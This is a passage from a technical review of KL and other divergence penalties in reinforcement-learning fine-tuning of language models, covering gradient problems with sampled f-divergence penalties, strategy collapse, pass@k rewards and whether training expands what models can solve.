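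The advantage was smaller in other tests. With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Wasserstein penalty won 53.2% of comparisons with reverse KL on TL;DR. On 5,000 programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter code model solved 8.79% with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32% with reverse KL, a difference of about 24 problems. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, Wasserstein scored highest at 4.27 and reverse KL lowest at 4.00, but alpha divergence and forward KL were within 0.03 of Wasserstein.

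The Wasserstein penalty was also easier to tune. Policies trained with it beat the reference over a broad range of β, whereas training with the f-divergences was stable only in narrow ranges. It still needed some tuning, since the best β was 0.05 for summaries and 0.0005 for conversations.

It is less clear that the distances between meanings caused the improvement. Embeddings from the larger Gemma model did not help the smaller one, and running 30 rounds of updates instead of 10 lowered the win rate against reverse KL from 60.8% to 53.6%. Na and colleagues did not try shuffling the distances between tokens, which would have tested the explanation directly.

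### Did exploding ratios cause the poor scores?

Na and colleagues attribute the poor TL;DR results of forward KL and total variation to probability ratios, which can become very large and make training unstable. Their penalty formula suggests a different explanation. For each f-divergence, they subtract β · f(t)/t from the reward for a sampled token. The policy's average of f(t)/t equals the divergence, so the penalty has the right value, but its gradient can still be wrong, as with the KL estimators described earlier. The gradient is right here only if f(t)/t equals f′(t) up to a constant. Among these six f-divergences, only reverse KL meets that condition.

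The table compares the penalties they used with the correct ones, both before multiplying by β. The correct penalties are shifted so that they are zero at t = 1 or, for total variation, jump from −½ to ½ there.

| Penalty | Used, t = 10^4 | Correct, t = 10^4 | Used, t = 0.001 | Correct, t = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 9.2 | 9.2 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Forward KL | −0.0009 | 1.0 | 6,908 | −999 |
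| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69 | 686 | −6.2 |
| Alpha | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1,875 | −61 |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | −0.50 |
| Chi-squared | 9,998 | 19,998 | 998 | −2.0 |

At t = 0.001, the policy almost never produces a token that the reference uses. The correct penalty is negative, which rewards the token and helps to restore it. Except for reverse KL, the penalties used are large and positive, so whenever the policy samples such a token, training makes it even less likely. Forward KL and total variation also apply almost no penalty, or at most ½β, to tokens that the reference never produces.

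So the poor TL;DR scores may reflect the sampled form of the penalties more than the divergences themselves. This is an inference from the formulas, and Na and colleagues did not test it. It fits the TL;DR results well. Ranking the six f-divergences by the penalty used at t = 10^4 gives the same order as ranking by win rate against the reference, and multiplying by the chosen β swaps only Jensen–Shannon and alpha. It does not fit HH-RLHF, where forward KL beat reverse KL, though with a β of only 0.0001. Large ratios alone are a poor explanation, because chi-squared penalizes them most and did well on TL;DR.

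The Wasserstein term is a marginal penalty, so it avoids this gradient problem, which may explain some of its lead. The experiment is also a fairly mild test of support mismatch, because training sampled only from the policy's 50 most probable tokens at each position.

### Forward KL on the reference's own samples

Forward KL worked much better in *The Choice of Divergence*, where Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed it from reference samples. They trained models on tasks with checkable answers. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each problem from the reference. If nearly all eight were correct, they saved the correct ones and penalised the policy for making them less likely. They applied no penalty to the other problems. For forward KL, the penalty is the average of −log policy(y) over the saved answers, which has the correct gradient for that divergence. Because they saved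 only correct answers, the effective reference is the original model conditioned on answering correctly.

They measured variety by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. BIRD tests the model on the task it was trained on, and Spider tests it on queries from other domains. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64.

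| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL, saved answers | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, saved answers | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

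All four methods improved the model's results on BIRD with one attempt but worsened them with sixteen attempts. The penalties on saved answers preserved much more of its ability on Spider and in mathematics. However, the reverse KL runs seem to have applied the penalty to every problem, so the choice of problems may matter as much as the divergence. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6, slightly above the original model, but accuracy with one attempt fell to 57.4.

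Because neither divergence does much to discourage new answers, this method suits tasks where a program checks the answers better than it suits RLHF.

### Dropping the penalty or resetting the reference

Developers disagree about whether training on checkable tasks needs a KL penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* contrasts two recipes from 2025. DAPO omits the penalty to let the policy move further from the reference policy, while ProRL's developers found that a carefully designed penalty improved reasoning and stability.

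ProRL also periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the policy after n stages would be the original reference reweighted by exp(n · reward/β). A single stage with β/n has the same optimum, so ten stages at β = 0.01 would produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.001. With resets, the KL penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but not its total distance from the original model. An output with zero probability under the original reference still has zero probability after every stage.

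At β = 0.001, even a fixed reference hardly limits which problems the optimal policy can solve. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the reward for a correct answer outweighs the penalty for a KL divergence of up to 1,000 nats. The optimal policy therefore almost always solves any problem that the reference solves with probability well above e^−1000. Training is limited much more by the need to sample a correct answer first.

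### Strategy collapse

The penalty can still affect how many ways of solving a problem remain after training. Suppose the reference policy uses two strategies equally often, and we treat each as a single output with a fixed reward, as Huang and colleagues do in their theorem on strategy collapse. The table gives the reward gap that reduces the lower-reward strategy to a given share.

| Share of the weaker strategy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
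|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6β | about 50β |
| 0.1% | 6.9β | about 500β |

With rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 and β = 0.001, the weaker strategy has a probability of about 10^−130 under reverse KL and 0.17% under forward KL. A few thousand samples from the forward-KL policy would almost certainly include it. Forward KL thus preserves strategies that already have probability under the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then drop abruptly under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. On the 2026 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.3% with plain GRPO, 43.3% with KL, 40.0% with Jensen–Shannon and 56.7% with the researchers' own method, Mesh Learning. Mesh Learning suggests four solution methods for each problem and penalises the policy only when one method's probability, relative to the reference, grows faster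 than the others'. The suggestions alone made little difference.

Their theory gives a better explanation of why one strategy takes over than of why accuracy then falls. They argue that a given accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies, and that training eventually leaves too few. But they count strategies for different problems separately, and the minimum is roughly 2N^P for N problems and accuracy P. With 500 problems and 80% accuracy, that is about 290 strategies, fewer than one per problem, so a model could keep only one strategy for each problem and still meet the minimum.

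### Rewarding success in several attempts

*Controlling Sharpening* keeps the reverse KL penalty but changes the reward. It studies sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on solutions that the model already finds easily. Instead of rewarding each correct answer equally, the modified objective rewards the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If the optimal policy solves a problem with probability p, this has the same effect as replacing β with

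β / (k · (1 − p)^(k − 1))

With k = 4, the penalty becomes 250 times stronger on a problem that the optimal policy solves 90% of the time, and about three times weaker on one it solves 10% of the time. This weakens the incentive to keep improving on easy problems.

The penalty on hard problems can weaken by at most a factor of k. If B is a set of correct proofs with reference probability 10^−100, the reward advantage B needs for a 1% share falls from 226β to 58β when k = 4.

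Experiments on the 2026 AIME showed the expected trade-off for two models. Training with k = 1 produced gains that shrank as the number of test-time attempts grew. Training with a larger k usually produced a smaller gain with one attempt but did better with many.

### Solutions beyond the base model's reach

Several measurements suggest that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model failed these problems when it always chose its most probable token, but it solved all 29 when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each. The researchers add that longer training can produce modest gains in reasoning.

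*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that training does not expand what a model can solve. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a drop that would amount to one problem in a set of 30. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites other work in which base models catch up with trained models when allowed many attempts, but says the question is still debated.

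The best evidence for expansion comes from changing the order of training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compared ordinary training with a curriculum designed around the limits of what the model could solve. Across several models and tests, ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8.

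The evidence from agents that use tools is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, in the most relevant category, training raised the number of questions an agent solved at least once in 64 attempts from 77 to 81. The agent gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The same agent's ability did not change on a mathematics test that did not involve tools.

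None of these tests can distinguish a solution that the base model lacks from one that it rarely finds. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Training may sample far more answers, so it can find and reinforce solutions that the tests missed.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal argument that training cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. For a single problem, this agrees with the earlier result for a reference that never succeeds. But a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to solve easier ones can raise the probability of solving harder ones, which could explain why a curriculum helps. The survey also notes that training on a stronger model's answers does raise pass@k. Developers who then use the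 resulting model as the reference no longer need reinforcement learning to find those solutions.
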